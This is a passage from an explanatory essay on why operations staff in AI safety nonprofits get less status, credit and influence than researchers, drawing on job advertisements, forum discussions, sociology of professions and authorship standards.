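# Why operations work is undervalued relative to research in AI safety organizations

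## What operations work is and what it means to undervalue it

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Its researchers test AI models for dangerous abilities, look for ways to make models behave as their developers intend, and advise governments on rules. Many of them work at nonprofits with at most a few dozen employees. Those nonprofits also employ non-researchers to run payroll, hire staff, look after the office, arrange visas and organize events. The field calls this work operations, or "ops".

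Researchers usually get more esteem than operations staff. Some people in the field think this is a serious mistake. Others think operations staff are fairly easy to find, in which case a smaller reward might be reasonable. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because its terms are vague. "Operations" covers everything from stocking the kitchen to running the organization, and people use "undervalued" to mean four different things: unglamorous, badly paid, hard to hire for, or indispensable.

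### A month of operations in a small nonprofit

Forethought is a nonprofit in Oxford that researches how the world might get through the arrival of superintelligent AI. In the summer of 2026 it had 15 staff and one person in operations, and it was advertising for a second (*Operations Associate / Manager*). Other research nonprofits have been at a similar stage. FAR.AI advertised for its first operations generalist in 2024 (*Operations Generalist*), and in 2026 the research lab Transluce advertised for someone to run its core functions while it grew from 15 employees to more than 30 (*Operations Generalist*).

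Much of the monthly work is financial. At LawAI, a think tank on law and artificial intelligence, a junior operations associate categorizes company card transactions, attaches the receipts and processes routine invoices. At Forethought, an outside provider handles payroll and bookkeeping, and the operations team manages the provider. Each month's accounts also need a month-end close, in which someone checks that they are complete and declares them final. METR is a nonprofit of about 25 people that measures whether leading AI models pose a serious threat, and its job advertisement, *Operations Lead*, lists setting up that close as one of the first duties.

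The rest of the month's work concerns people and their tools. A new researcher needs accounts, a contract, benefits and perhaps a visa, and when a fellow leaves, someone has to shut down their accounts. At LawAI, staff ask questions, such as how parental leave works, in a chat channel that the associate monitors all day. The associate answers what they can and passes on the rest. Every quarter, operations staff prepare a budget at METR and organize a research retreat at Forethought. Forethought also expects much of the job to be one-off projects, and it wants its operations staff to keep its computer systems secure while researchers connect AI tools they have built themselves.

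All this comes from job advertisements, so it shows what employers plan to hand over and not how the hours actually fall.

### Two opposite meanings of the word

This usage may seem odd to someone who has worked in a factory. *Porter's Value Chain*, a summary from Cambridge's Institute for Manufacturing, describes a scheme that the business scholar Michael Porter published in 1985. Porter defines operations as all the activities that turn inputs into products and services. He classes operations as a primary activity, alongside logistics, sales and after-sales service, and treats human resources, accounting, legal work and finance as secondary. By his definition, an AI safety nonprofit's operations would be its research.

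In AI safety organizations, "operations" means work that supports the core work, rather than the core work itself. *Operations management*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, defines people in operations as those who enable everyone else to focus on their core tasks. Management textbooks have clearer terms. A line function directly advances the organization's core work, and a staff function supports the line with specialist services. In a research nonprofit, research is the line function and operations is mostly a staff function.

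Whether operations work is line work or staff work depends on what the organization produces. MATS, for example, is a nonprofit that trains new AI safety researchers through a fellowship. The duties in its *Operations Generalist (Berkeley)* posting include housing for the fellows and the symposium that ends the program. Because MATS exists to provide the fellowship, running the symposium is line work, even under an operations title. If the same person organizes a retreat for MATS employees, that is staff work.

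US tax reporting makes a similar division. The IRS requires charities that file Form 990 to divide their spending between program services, fundraising, and "management and general". General legal services, accounting, human resources, office management and board meetings all count as "management and general", as do staff meetings unless they concern a specific program. Nonprofit Quarterly argued that the form's true audience is donors, rating agencies and journalists, who turn to the page with this breakdown to look for overhead. Funders therefore see much operations work reported in a category that many of them would like to be small.

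### Hard ops, soft ops and the jobs on the border

People in the field distinguish hard ops from soft ops. Hard ops is work from a standard profession, such as accounting, payroll or law. An accountant with ten years at a furniture company can do it, because the rules for closing the books are the same at any organization. Soft ops requires judgment about the field. Someone who designs a fellowship or decides which candidates to pursue needs a view on what AI safety lacks. The word "generalist" covers founders and grantmakers as well as soft ops, so a claim about generalists may not apply to operations.

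80,000 Hours' guide *Scaling organisations making AI go well* reports that employers tend to require less knowledge of AI safety for roles they can define more tightly, such as building HR or IT systems.

A single operations job often requires both ordinary professional skill and judgment about the organization's priorities. METR's operations lead needs accounting skill for the month-end close, but also builds a quarterly budget process that is meant to drive METR's spending decisions, which seems hard to do well without some idea of which research deserves the money. Similarly, a lawyer can assess how risky a visa application is, but deciding how much legal risk to accept for one researcher depends on the organization's priorities.

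Job titles are a poor guide to jobs that combine operations and research. Classifying hours instead of people works better, and it settles most of the hard cases or at least shows why they are hard. The IRS requires charities to do this with salaries. If an employee spends 40% of their time on fundraising and 60% on managing programs, the charity must split the salary 40 to 60 and may not count all of it as program work.

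A chief operating officer (COO) helps the other leaders make strategic decisions and then builds the systems that carry them out, such as management structures, hiring and compensation. The role combines soft ops with leadership, and COOs in the field almost always delegate payroll and taxes, according to 80,000 Hours. A COO has far more say than an office manager, so a statement about how organizations treat "operations staff" can be true of office managers but not of COOs.

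A chief of staff frees up time for one leader, usually the chief executive, by taking over part of that leader's work. This is also soft ops, but the tasks vary with the leader's job. If the chief executive directs the research, the chief of staff will take over some of that direction.

Research managers have the most mixed role, combining research and operations. MATS's *Research Manager* describes a job that includes giving feedback on papers, helping to plan projects and maintaining MATS's own systems. In *About my Job*, a research manager in MATS's London office reports spending less than half the working week on direct research management in 2025. The rest went to managing other research managers and to projects that included events, a catering system and a search for office space. Helping a fellow choose the next experiment belongs with research, while work on the catering system is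 clearly operations. This is one person's account, and the writer warns that the mix varies a lot between colleagues.

Research engineers write the software that experiments run on, and they belong with research. METR lists its software engineers for evaluation tools under "Engineering and Research", apart from "Operations", and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, divides its vacancies into "Technical Staff" and "Generalist and Operations Staff". Some programming is support work, though. Palisade Research's *Technical Operations Specialist* describes a job writing Python or JavaScript to connect office systems and to track measures such as how fast the organization spends its money. The border sometimes looks arbitrary. For example, METR has advertised a research engineer for its human data pipeline under research and a "Human Data Lead" under operations.

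### Four kinds of reward

An organization, or the field around it, can reward work in four ways.

Status is the respect and deference people give someone because of their role. It affects whose opinions colleagues seek and how people at a conference respond to someone's job title. Credit is public acknowledgment of who contributed to a result, for instance in a paper's list of authors. Pay is salary and benefits. Influence is a say in decisions about what to work on, whom to hire and how to spend money.

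Pay, credit, status and influence don't always go together. A COO may have influence without credit, shaping an organization for years while hardly anyone outside it knows their name. MATS reports that some of its research managers have become co-authors of conference papers they supported, a kind of support that other employers might leave uncredited. Pay and credit are also easier for outsiders to observe, because salary ranges and author lists are often public. Status depends on other people's attitudes, and people tend to exercise influence in meetings without public minutes.

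### Marginal value, and what "undervalued" should mean

Whether a reward is too small depends on the value of the work, which can mean its total value or its marginal value. Total value is what the organization would lose without the entire function. Marginal value is what one more person in the role adds. If V(n) is the value of everything the organization produces with n people in a role, the marginal value of the nth person is V(n) − V(n−1).

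Payroll can have a large total value even when an additional payroll officer adds little. Suppose a hypothetical nonprofit has 15 employees and its research is worth $3 million a year. If nobody ran the payroll, the employees would eventually leave and the research would stop, so payroll has a total value of about $3 million. If all 15 salaries already go out on time, a second payroll officer would catch an occasional error and cover for holidays, which might be worth $5,000.

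Even the first officer adds less than $3 million, because an organization without one would almost always use an outside provider, as Forethought does, rather than leave its staff unpaid. The officer's contribution is the improvement over that provider.

An organization could not base rewards on total value anyway. The research team also has a total value of $3 million, since there would be no research without it, and so do the bank account and the electricity supply. Together these add up to several times what the nonprofit produces. Nothing would happen without operations, but the same is true of the researchers, so this is no basis for dividing a budget between them.

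Marginal value is hard to measure. In 2017, 80,000 Hours surveyed leaders in effective altruism, a movement with close ties to AI safety that aims to do as much good as possible with limited resources. It asked them how much they would pay to gain more hires like their recent ones, taking into account that they could hire someone else. That question comes close to measuring marginal value, but the answers were leaders' guesses, and the survey grouped operations with research, management and outreach.

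With this in hand, undervaluation has a definition: an organization undervalues work when it rewards the work, in status, credit, pay or influence, below what its marginal value justifies. "Justifies" still needs a yardstick. A charity pays nobody the full worth of what they do for the world, researchers included, so a comparison of salaries with social value in dollars would make nearly every good employee look undervalued. The natural yardstick is how the same organization treats research. It undervalues operations relative to research if a given amount of marginal value brings a smaller reward in an operations job than in a research job:

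reward for operations ÷ marginal value of operations < reward for research ÷ marginal value of research

Nobody could fill in this formula exactly, especially for status, but it shows that evidence about rewards is only half of what the claim needs. The formula also fits influence less well than pay, because whoever best understands two experiments should choose between them, however valuable a colleague's work may be. An organization gives operations staff too little influence when it ignores them on matters they know about, such as whether it can absorb ten new hires by spring.

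The usual complaints about operations work don't by themselves show that it is undervalued. Its low status may match its contribution, and low pay may reflect a junior post or a cheaper city. Employers who struggle to fill a job could be offering too little, but a field that has grown quickly will have vacancies even where its offers are fair. Calling work essential, as payroll is, describes its total value rather than the value of adding more of it.

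A hypothetical bookkeeper does careful, routine work that colleagues rarely think about, and earns what a researcher of equal marginal value would earn. By this definition, the bookkeeper is not undervalued in pay, but is undervalued in status if a researcher who added the same modest value would be more respected. An employer might try to make up for this with extra pay, which could make the job fair overall without closing the status gap.

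In another case, a chief of staff earns as much as a senior researcher and drafts most of a report that appears under the chief executive's name. The chief of staff gets too little credit, since a researcher who had written the same pages would expect to be an author. A salary survey would not show this, which is a reason to look at the four rewards separately before asking whether one offsets another.

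In the last case, a researcher whom everyone admires works on a question that six equally good people are already pursuing. The seventh adds little, so the admiration exceeds the marginal value of the work. If an operations manager gets exactly the reward that the job's marginal value justifies, operations still comes out behind research in the formula. The gap comes from overvaluing research, and raising the manager's reward would close it only by overvaluing operations too.

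## Why researchers rank above operations staff

Most of the evidence about status in AI safety organizations comes from one group exercise, a few public statements and the comments on them. Much of it concerns effective altruism in general. It is still relevant because that movement has close ties to AI safety, but it is not a survey of AI safety staff.

Status is an attitude, so an outsider has to infer it from how people behave. A nonprofit that invites its researchers to a retreat but not its office manager has shown whom it regards as part of the team. Decisions are harder to interpret, because people may stay out of a decision for lack of relevant knowledge. Leaving the operations lead out of a choice between two experiments is therefore weak evidence of low status, compared with leaving them out of a decision about opening a second office.

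The ranking also shows in how colleagues use each other's time. Some of this is efficiency, since it may make sense for an assistant to book a senior researcher's flights. It starts to look like rank when researchers hand over tasks that they could finish faster than they could explain. Career changes can reveal the ranking too. If people move into operations only after research has gone badly, and feel they must explain the move, they don't see the two careers as equals.

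### What operations staff complained about in 2022

In April 2022, operations staff from roughly 8 to 12 organizations aligned with effective altruism met to identify the most important problems in their work and look for solutions. Vaidehi Agarwalla and Amber Dawn (2023) published the notes as *Some problems in operations at EA orgs*. The participants settled on four themes: bad knowledge management, unrealistic expectations, bad delegation and a lack of respect for operations.

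The notes record roughly how often people raised some of the points. Lack of appreciation or respect came up three times, as did work for which staff were overqualified. Limited influence on decisions came up twice, as did knowing too little about the organization's strategy or working in isolation from colleagues. Problems with processes and systems, which have no obvious connection to status, came up most often, at four times.

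The complaints reported without a count are more specific, and they match the signs of a ranking fairly well. Some participants had not been invited to retreats. One group listed exclusion from strategic decisions "that are ops-relevant", so the exclusion can't be explained by operations staff having nothing to contribute. Others had to "translate" emails for busier people or keep refilling the drinks, which someone illustrated with a drawing of Sisyphus pushing a rock up a hill. Participants saw in such requests an "inherent assumption that the ops person's time is less valuable". One group also objected to being given tasks that the person delegating could have done better or faster, which made no sense even on that assumption.

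Some of this may have causes other than disrespect. One complaint in the notes is that employers don't know what "ops" means, and an employer who doesn't know what a job involves will delegate badly even to someone they admire. Having too much to do, which also came up twice, is common in small organizations whatever the role.

The exercise is also weak evidence about how common the problem is. Three mentions of disrespect among about a dozen people show little more than that it exists. Agarwalla and Amber Dawn describe the tallies as estimates, and the participants did not vote on every item. Community-building organizations were overrepresented, as were, to a lesser degree, organizations concerned with the long-run future, a group that overlaps with AI safety. They do not report how many of the organizations worked on AI safety. The participants chose to attend a session about problems,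 and the aim was to find things to improve, not to compare these jobs with jobs at other nonprofits or companies. Researchers might have described the same workplaces differently.

As remedies, participants wanted invitations to retreats, dinners and decision-making meetings, and the power to refuse requests. They also suggested a day of appreciation for operations. An appreciation day would be easy to arrange but would not change any ranking, whereas the power to refuse requests would change whose time people can treat as less valuable.

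### Statements from people who recruit

In August 2024, Peter Wildeford, who was recruiting many researchers at the time, wrote in *Peter Wildeford's Quick takes* that a "deep thinking researcher" has "way higher status" in effective altruism than someone in operations, management or another "doer" role. He described people who persist with research even though they are clearly strong in operations, and who refuse to consider operations until they have plainly failed at research. Wildeford had felt the pull toward research himself. He started out as a researcher, considered himself average or worse at it, and moved into management, where he thinks he did much more good.

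This is only Wildeford's impression, which he called a "general vibe", but it carries some weight because he had done both kinds of work and watched many people choose between them. The "doer" category includes both managers with authority over researchers and people who process invoices, and the status gap with researchers may be much larger for the second group. Wildeford also believed that operations and management often have more impact than research. Abraham Rowe, the former chief operating officer of the research organization Rethink Priorities, does not share that view, though he could still agree with Wildeford about status.

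A reader, Joseph Lemien, asked Wildeford whether operations careers should have higher status than they do now or higher status than research careers. These proposals differ because someone could accept that researchers deserve more esteem than operations staff and still think the gap is too big.

In its 2026 career review, 80,000 Hours says that contributions like research often get "more acclaim" than operations or strategy work, and calls this a mistake. It lists the gap among the career's downsides and adds that it is especially large outside the organization, where people may not see what operations staff contribute. Because 80,000 Hours is trying to persuade people to take these jobs, it has little reason to invent a drawback, but it does have a reason to call the low acclaim undeserved. Its description of the gap is therefore more convincing than its claim that the gap is a mistake.

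### Appreciated, and sometimes in charge

Some operations staff report a warmer reception. *Some Scattered Thoughts on Operations*, a post from around the start of 2021 by someone a year into full-time operations work, describes operations staff as "highly appreciated" in effective altruism and at its organizations. The author's trouble was with people outside the movement, who tended to assume that the author wanted to do something different in the long run.

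This conflicts with the complaints of 2022, though perhaps less than it seems to. Organizations differ, and neither one happy employee nor a dozen frustrated ones are necessarily representative. Appreciation is also different from status. People can thank a colleague sincerely and often without ever thinking to ask for that colleague's view of the strategy. The same post recommends a "butler mindset" of being as useful as possible to the employer, and an employer can appreciate a good butler without treating the butler as an equal.

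Senior operators are harder to fit into a simple ranking that puts researchers above operations staff. A chief operating officer helps make the kind of strategic decisions that the 2022 participants felt excluded from. Malo Bourgon was chief operating officer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organizations, before becoming its chief executive. In an earlier guide, Bourgon told 80,000 Hours that great junior operations staff can often "eat their boss's job", meaning that they take over more and more of the boss's work. 80,000 Hours also reports that many organizations prefer to train early-career employees and promote them into senior positions, because experienced outsiders who understand the field are hard to find.

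An experienced hiring manager raised a related objection in a comment on a 2025 forum post about AI safety careers. The manager wrote that people who lead organizations and set strategy probably have the most status in the field, and that policy experts also rank fairly high. The manager thought management and communications rank lower than they should, mostly because people with technical backgrounds underestimate them.

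If that is right, the people who set an organization's direction rank highest, whatever their background, and researchers rank above the people who support them. This ranking fits the evidence better than one that places all research above all operations. It also means that a chief operating officer's success is poor evidence of how colleagues treat the person who orders the laptops.

### Where the ranking might come from

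One explanation is how people enter the field. Many become interested in AI safety by reading arguments about it, and the first people they admire are the ones who wrote those arguments. They then get noticed by writing something themselves. Writing helps even candidates for senior operations roles. 80,000 Hours advises them to write because several hiring managers find it easier to advance candidates who have published their thoughts on AI safety online.

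A community that recruits through ideas is likely to respect writers as well as researchers, even writers who never run an experiment. Ryan Kidd, who helps lead the training program MATS, makes a similar claim in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). Kidd argues that the field undervalues founders and "field-builders" relative to researchers and prolific writers, and calls this difference a "status gradient". Kidd describes the post as a set of hot takes with thin support, and admits to a conflict of interest as a founder and field-builder. If recruiting through ideas explains the gap, employees who came through an ordinary job advertisement should see less of it than employees who came through the essays. An organization could check this with a short questionnaire.

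Researchers may also rank higher because they found and run the organizations. Founders decide whom to promote and whom to invite to meetings. A founder who spent years in research can tell a brilliant experiment from a competent one, but may not recognize brilliant accounting. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, MATS reports that 10% of its pre-2025 alumni have founded AI safety organizations, and most MATS fellows train as researchers. In the discussion of the 2022 notes, Rowe called it a fairly common problem that people become managers because they are good at research, a skill that seems unlikely to predict whether they can manage.

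If this account is right, the ranking should vary between organizations. It should be weaker where the chief executive rose through operations, as at MIRI, and fade when a researcher-founder hands over to a professional manager. Nobody appears to have compared organizations in this way. Founders also have little control over whom strangers at a conference want to meet, so the account does not easily explain the gap in acclaim outside organizations, which 80,000 Hours thinks is larger than the gap inside them.

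Kidd's complaint is also a problem for the idea that founders decide who gets respect, since they presumably wouldn't choose to rank below researchers. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* suggests a possible answer. The commenter thinks the best organizations had founders who also wrote a lot and developed their own understanding of the problem while running the organization. Such founders would have high status for their thinking rather than for running an organization.

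### Closeness to pure knowledge

The sociologist Andrew Abbott proposed a more general explanation in 1981. He argued that members of a profession most respect colleagues whose work stays closest to the profession's pure knowledge and involves the fewest outside complications. A lawyer who argues points of law before an appeal court would rank above one who spends the day calming divorcing couples, even if the couples need the help more.

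Applying this to AI safety means treating the field as a single profession, whose core knowledge concerns how advanced AI might cause harm and how to prevent it. Payroll is then about as impure as work can be. The theory also predicts a similar ranking within operations, which the other explanations don't obviously predict. Soft ops should rank above hard ops, so a chief of staff who drafts a strategy should get more respect than an accountant of equal skill. Among researchers, theorists should rank above the engineers who keep the experiments running, and none of these rankings should depend on how useful the work is.

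Tests of Abbott's theory in older professions have given mixed results. In *Work and honor in the law* (2001), Rebecca Sandefur analyzed how a sample of Chicago lawyers judged the prestige of different kinds of legal work. She found some support both for Abbott's theory and for a rival theory, in which lawyers gain prestige from powerful clients. The lawyers did esteem work that was free of non-legal considerations, but they also thought more highly of serving large, rich organizations than of serving people with little wealth or power.

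If prestige comes from the client, as the rival theory holds, a famous researcher's personal assistant should rank above the person who runs payroll for the entire staff, although neither does anything resembling research. Comparing the status of such jobs could help distinguish the two theories.

Medicine fits Abbott's theory less well. *Swedish doctors choice of medical speciality and associations with cultural capital* studied roughly 270 doctors, and 69% of respondents gave surgery high status. Only 6% said the same of laboratory specialties, the same share as for geriatrics and just below the 7% for psychiatry. Laboratory doctors work on samples and seldom have to deal with a patient's family or housing, so a preference for purity would seem to put them near the top. A defender of the theory could reply that medicine's core knowledge is about treating people and that surgery is the most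 concentrated form of treatment, but then the theory's prediction depends heavily on what one counts as the core.

In the Swedish study, a quarter of the primary care doctors gave primary care high status, compared with 5% of the surgeons. Operations staff and researchers may likewise disagree about the status of operations, and the 2022 notes include only one side's view.

*Professional Impurities* (Liu, 2020) criticizes Abbott's theory more broadly. Liu argues that professional work constantly mixes with clients' wishes, organizational demands and politics, and that some of these impurities raise a professional's status while others threaten it. That would help explain the status of senior operators. A chief operating officer's days are full of impure work such as budgets and internal disputes, but the work comes with power over the organization, which people tend to respect.

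### Fellowships and the status loop

In *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers* (2025), Chris Clay blames the way the field trains newcomers, pointing out that nearly all full-time fellowships for entering AI safety are for researchers. Ambitious young people see these fellowships as "established markers of success" and compete for them, though they might have done better writing to organizations that needed other skills. Those who get in are more motivated to stay in the field, and they leave with a credential that makes employers favor them even for jobs outside research. The next newcomers see that a research fellowship helps people get almost any job in the field, so they apply for one.

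Clay illustrates the hiring step with two imaginary applicants for a senior job managing people. Applicant A did MATS, became a researcher and then a research manager. Applicant B has an MBA and years of management experience at a technology company, and discovered AI safety in mid-career. Clay expects many employers to see A as more committed to the mission, even if B has given money and started a local AI safety group, because A's ordinary career path happens to include the signals employers look for.

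In a comment on this post, the hiring manager who ranked leadership highest would also choose A, but for a different reason. The commenter has trained people like A to be adequate managers, and doubts that B could learn enough of the technical material to set priorities well. A former civil servant agreed, and described teaching mathematics to non-technical staff at one organization until all of them dropped out. If these commenters are right, part of what Clay sees as status is a reasonable judgment about skills. But that judgment is about managing research, and is no reason to prefer a former researcher for a job in finance or human resources.

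The hiring manager conceded to Clay that employers know what MATS is and what doing well there looks like. Of four successful hires with less conventional backgrounds, the manager thought two or three might have been rejected if the person reading their applications had not recognized what made them special. A familiar credential can therefore help researchers even when the employer doesn't particularly admire research.

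Clay spent about 30 hours on the question and reports medium confidence in the feedback argument. The argument draws on conversations, and Clay thanks Wildeford among two dozen people, so their accounts are not entirely independent. Clay had also spent six months applying for fellowships without success.

The loop explains why a ranking persists better than it explains why the ranking began. Whoever decided that the first fellowships should be for researchers presumably already thought research mattered most. Selectivity can't fully explain the ranking either, because by Clay's account the few non-research fellowships are even harder to get into, and they have not made operations glamorous. If the argument is right, well-known programs for other careers would narrow the gap. About nine months later, one reader noted that MATS had added a field-building track, but it was too early to see results.

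### Universities, laboratories and start-ups

Of these causes, only the fellowships are specific to AI safety, and Wildeford suspected that the ranking holds for "probably the world at large". Linda Linsefors, commenting on the 2022 notes, saw the same division in a university research lab, where research is the core work, teaching may or may not be, and administration is everything else. Agarwalla guessed that effective altruists say "operations" because "administration" sounds unappealing. If so, they use the word to avoid the low status of university administration.

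Particle physicists have made similar complaints about their own field. *Climate of the Field* (2022), a report from an American particle physics planning exercise, describes technical and operational staff during the pandemic as "vitally needed and completely forgotten at the same time" and warns that skilled people may leave for places where they feel better appreciated or better paid. The passage is testimony rather than data.

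For *To Hive or to Hold?* (2015), Huising spent two years studying the people responsible for laboratory safety at a large American research university. The study followed two groups in the same 71 labs, one overseeing radioactive materials and the other biological ones. The radiation staff did a lot of menial work in the labs. Researchers often treated them poorly, and because of constant turnover there were always newcomers who lacked basic respect for them. Huising remarks that researchers would probably be surprised to learn that the person lying under the bench to check a sink had a PhD in nuclear medicine.

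The biosafety officers dressed for the office, left menial tasks to others and saw researchers mainly at training sessions and annual inspections. This did little for their authority. Researchers made 13 complaints about the officers' rules, 11 of which reached management, and managers took away several of the officers' core tasks. Researchers also made seven complaints about the radiation staff, but none went beyond the labs. Both groups had told researchers to keep lab doors closed, but only the biosafety officers had to drop the rule. Being useful every day had given the radiation staff more authority than one would expect from their image.

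Low respect for support staff is common in universities too, and staff can have influence despite it. This complicates the remedy some of the 2022 participants wanted, which was to free operations staff from tasks beneath them. Fixing a researcher's sink may lower someone's prestige and still make the researcher more willing to listen to them. An operations manager probably learns less about anybody's work by refilling the drinks than by fixing a sink.

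It is unclear whether AI safety organizations copied their ranking of researchers above operations staff from universities. Researchers who trained in academic labs could have brought the habit with them, or any organization whose main product is knowledge might develop the same ranking independently. If the field copied it, organizations full of former academics should have a larger status gap between the two groups than those that hire from industry, even when both do the same kind of research. There seems to be no study of this.

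Another commenter on the 2022 notes, a self-described outsider, had worked with very senior and busy company executives who answered their own email. In effective altruism, the commenter joked, people with two years of experience seemed to need someone with one year of experience to read theirs. Rowe thought the email example sounded like either an assistant's normal job or a bad arrangement. He also suggested that operations staff may be better off in one respect in effective altruism than at many other nonprofits, which are under pressure to keep administrative spending low and so push paperwork onto program staff. He did not think effective altruist organizations faced the same pressure.

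A commenter on *Some Scattered Thoughts on Operations* who had moved from effective altruism toward technology start-ups was surprised by how differently people there talked. They often said that "Ideas are cheap; execution is everything", and the commenter thought operations probably felt less low-status as a result. A possible reason, raised in another comment, is that a start-up can try to sell its product and see what happens. A clever plan that nobody carries out won't win customers. A research nonprofit may wait years to learn whether its ideas were any good, and in the meantime its staff and funders mostly have to judge it by the quality of its thinking.

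Start-ups may admire "execution", but they largely mean building and selling the product, which is the company's core work. That admiration may not extend to support staff such as bookkeepers. In a research nonprofit, the equivalent of execution would be running the experiments and finishing the paper.

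## Who gets credit, and why good operations work goes unnoticed

Credit for a particular result is different from the status that comes with a role. A junior researcher who is ninth of twelve authors on a well-known paper gets some credit for it but may have little status at work.

Credit can turn into status over a career. Researchers' names stay on their papers when they change jobs, so a stranger reading a CV can look up the work and judge it. An operations manager who built a good budget process leaves it with the old employer, so the next employer can't examine it and has to ask someone who was there.

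### What an organization can count

In its September 2026 advertisement for an operations generalist, MATS introduces itself by saying that it has trained over 630 researchers since 2021 and that its fellows have produced more than 215 papers with over 17,000 citations. It then credits its operations team with keeping "all of this running", but gives no figures for the team's work. Among the reasons not to apply, MATS warns that operations is "largely invisible" when it goes well and that many of the wins are "things that quietly did not break". 80,000 Hours has similarly warned prospective operations staff that people take good work for granted and that everyone is annoyed by a mistake.

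Anyone can read a paper, but colleagues can see the value of a visa that arrived on time only by imagining the months the researcher might otherwise have spent stuck abroad. Often only the person who handled the application knows how likely that delay was.

MATS could publish numbers for operations too, such as events held or expense claims paid, but these would mostly measure how busy the team was. Citations are a flawed measure of research, but they suggest that somebody used it. Counts of operations work can even fall as the work improves, because a better expense system should mean fewer questions for the team to answer.

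A job advertisement is weak evidence of how an organization assigns credit, because it is written to attract applicants. The acknowledgments in papers and the staff named in annual reports would be better evidence. An organization could count how many operations staff it thanked by name in its last ten papers, and note what it thanked them for.

### Stars and guardians

Research and operations also differ in how their successes and failures are distributed. In *Toward a Theory of Mobility and Behavior in Organizations* (1981), David Jacobs argued that positions differ in how much one person's performance can affect the organization's success. He described three common types of position and used them to explain, among other things, how people move between employers and how organizations control their staff. James Baron and David Kreps later used his typology in their textbook *Strategic Human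 Resources* (1999).

In a star role, most attempts make little difference, but a rare success is very valuable. In a guardian role, excellent work looks much like adequate work, but failures do serious damage. Baron and Kreps call the remaining type foot soldiers, whose individual performance matters little either way. Restocking the office kitchen is foot-soldier work, while payroll, visas and computer security are closer to guardian work.

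A hypothetical researcher and a hypothetical operations manager can be worth the same on average and still look very different from year to year:

| | Researcher (star) | Operations manager (guardian) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year (95% chance) | $0 | $200,000 gain |
| Exceptional year (5% chance) | $2 million gain | $1.8 million loss |
| Average per year | $100,000 gain | $100,000 gain |

Now suppose a better researcher would have a 10% chance of a breakthrough each year instead of 5%, and a better operations manager would never have a disaster. Either improvement is worth another $100,000 a year on average.

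An observer who sees only results can recognize a better researcher more easily than a better manager. Suppose the observer starts out thinking that each person is equally likely to be ordinary or better. If the researcher has at least one breakthrough in five years, the chance that the researcher is better rises from 50% to about 64%. If the manager has no disasters in that time, the chance that the manager is better rises only to about 56%, because 77% of ordinary managers would have the same record. But a single disaster lowers that chance to zero, while five years without a breakthrough lower the researcher's chance only to about 43%.

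Even without any prejudice against operations, an observer who judges by results alone therefore learns most about researchers from their best results, but most about operations managers from what goes wrong. A colleague who knows that someone tests the backups every month, or caught a payroll error the day before payday, has much better evidence than a clean record. People outside the organization rarely know such things.

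### A conference organizer and a safety evaluator

The two types don't correspond neatly to operations and research. A conference organizer has guardian duties, such as making sure the venue is safe and the speakers have visas. But a brilliant organizer might also invite two people who would never otherwise have met and go on to start an important research group. Most conferences produce nothing like that, and one that does could be worth more than all the others, which makes the organizer a star. A recruiter who spots an exceptional candidate everyone else has overlooked is a star too.

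Researchers can also have the job of guarding against harm. An evaluator who tests a new AI model for dangerous abilities may do excellent work and correctly find nothing alarming. A careless evaluator would often reach the same conclusion, because many models lack those abilities. Carelessness matters when a model does have a dangerous ability and the evaluator misses it.

Yet the evaluator is an author of the report whatever the tests find, while the organizer's name appears on none of the new research group's papers. The distinction between stars and guardians can explain why a breakthrough impresses people more than a clean record. Customs about whom to name, rather than this distinction, explain why a guardian in research gets a byline and a star in operations doesn't.

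Credit also depends on who else was involved. *Study: Star Employees Get Most of the Credit—and Blame*, published by Lab Manager, describes Cornell University research on collaborations with "star" employees, who perform exceptionally well and are widely known among their peers. Stars tended to get more than their share of the credit when a project went well and more than their share of the blame when it failed. An unknown organizer who runs a workshop with a famous researcher might therefore get little credit if it succeeds but some protection if it goes badly. Payroll staff seem less likely to have this protection, because they usually have no famous collaborator to take the blame.

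### What authorship rules allow

Medical journals have unusually explicit rules about credit. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, an author must meet four criteria:

- They made a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analyzing or interpreting its data.
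- They drafted the paper or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content.
- They approved the final version.
- They agreed to be accountable for the work, including helping to resolve questions about its accuracy or integrity.

Under ICMJE's rules, general administrative support does not by itself qualify anyone for authorship. Neither does raising the money or generally supervising a research group, so the rules also exclude some prominent people. However, ICMJE also wants papers to acknowledge contributors who don't qualify as authors and to specify what they did, so following the rules doesn't justify leaving out an operations employee who helped with a paper.

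The rules may even make some operations staff authors. ICMJE recommends that everyone who meets the first criterion get the chance to review and approve the draft, so colleagues shouldn't exclude someone by never showing them the paper. An operations employee who recruits a study's participants and manages the collection of results has arguably made a substantial contribution to acquiring the data. This might apply to METR's "Human Data Lead", a job it has advertised under operations.

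AI safety organizations mostly don't publish in medical journals, so they can be more or less generous than this. They could also borrow a more detailed system. NISO's *Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT)*, which became an American national standard in 2022, lists 14 kinds of contribution to research. Besides roles such as formal analysis, software and writing the original draft, NISO's *CRediT role descriptors* include project administration (managing and coordinating the planning and execution of research) and resources (providing materials, instruments or computing). An operations specialist who keeps a study on schedule fits the first, and one who arranges its computing power probably fits the second.

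The list doesn't determine who is an author, and NISO allows its use for contributions that have nothing to do with authorship. Under the medical publisher BMJ's *Authorship and contributorship*, each paper names its authors at the top and ends with a statement about who did what, which may include people who are not authors.

These systems work best for operations staff who helped with a particular study. A bookkeeper helps with all of an organization's papers about equally. An organization that publishes 20 papers a year could thank its bookkeeper in each one, but readers would learn nothing about the individual papers. An annual report seems a better place, because the bookkeeper's work supports the whole organization. The report could describe what changed, for instance that the finance team now closes the accounts in five days instead of twenty.

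Lists of contributions also leave out how much each person did. Someone who scheduled two meetings and someone who kept a failing study going could both be listed under "project administration". ICMJE acknowledges that such lists don't settle how much someone must contribute, or how well, to qualify as an author.

### Boyle's technicians and Edison's boardinghouse

Scientists were leaving helpers out of their accounts long before journals had contributor lists. *The Invisible Technician* (Shapin, 1989) describes the paid assistants of Robert Boyle, the seventeenth-century natural philosopher. They did much of the experimental work in his laboratory, but his accounts rarely name them. According to *Invisible Technicians, Instrument-makers and Artisans* (2016), Shapin suggested, a little mischievously, that when scientists did mention their technicians, they were usually explaining a mistake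 or an accident.

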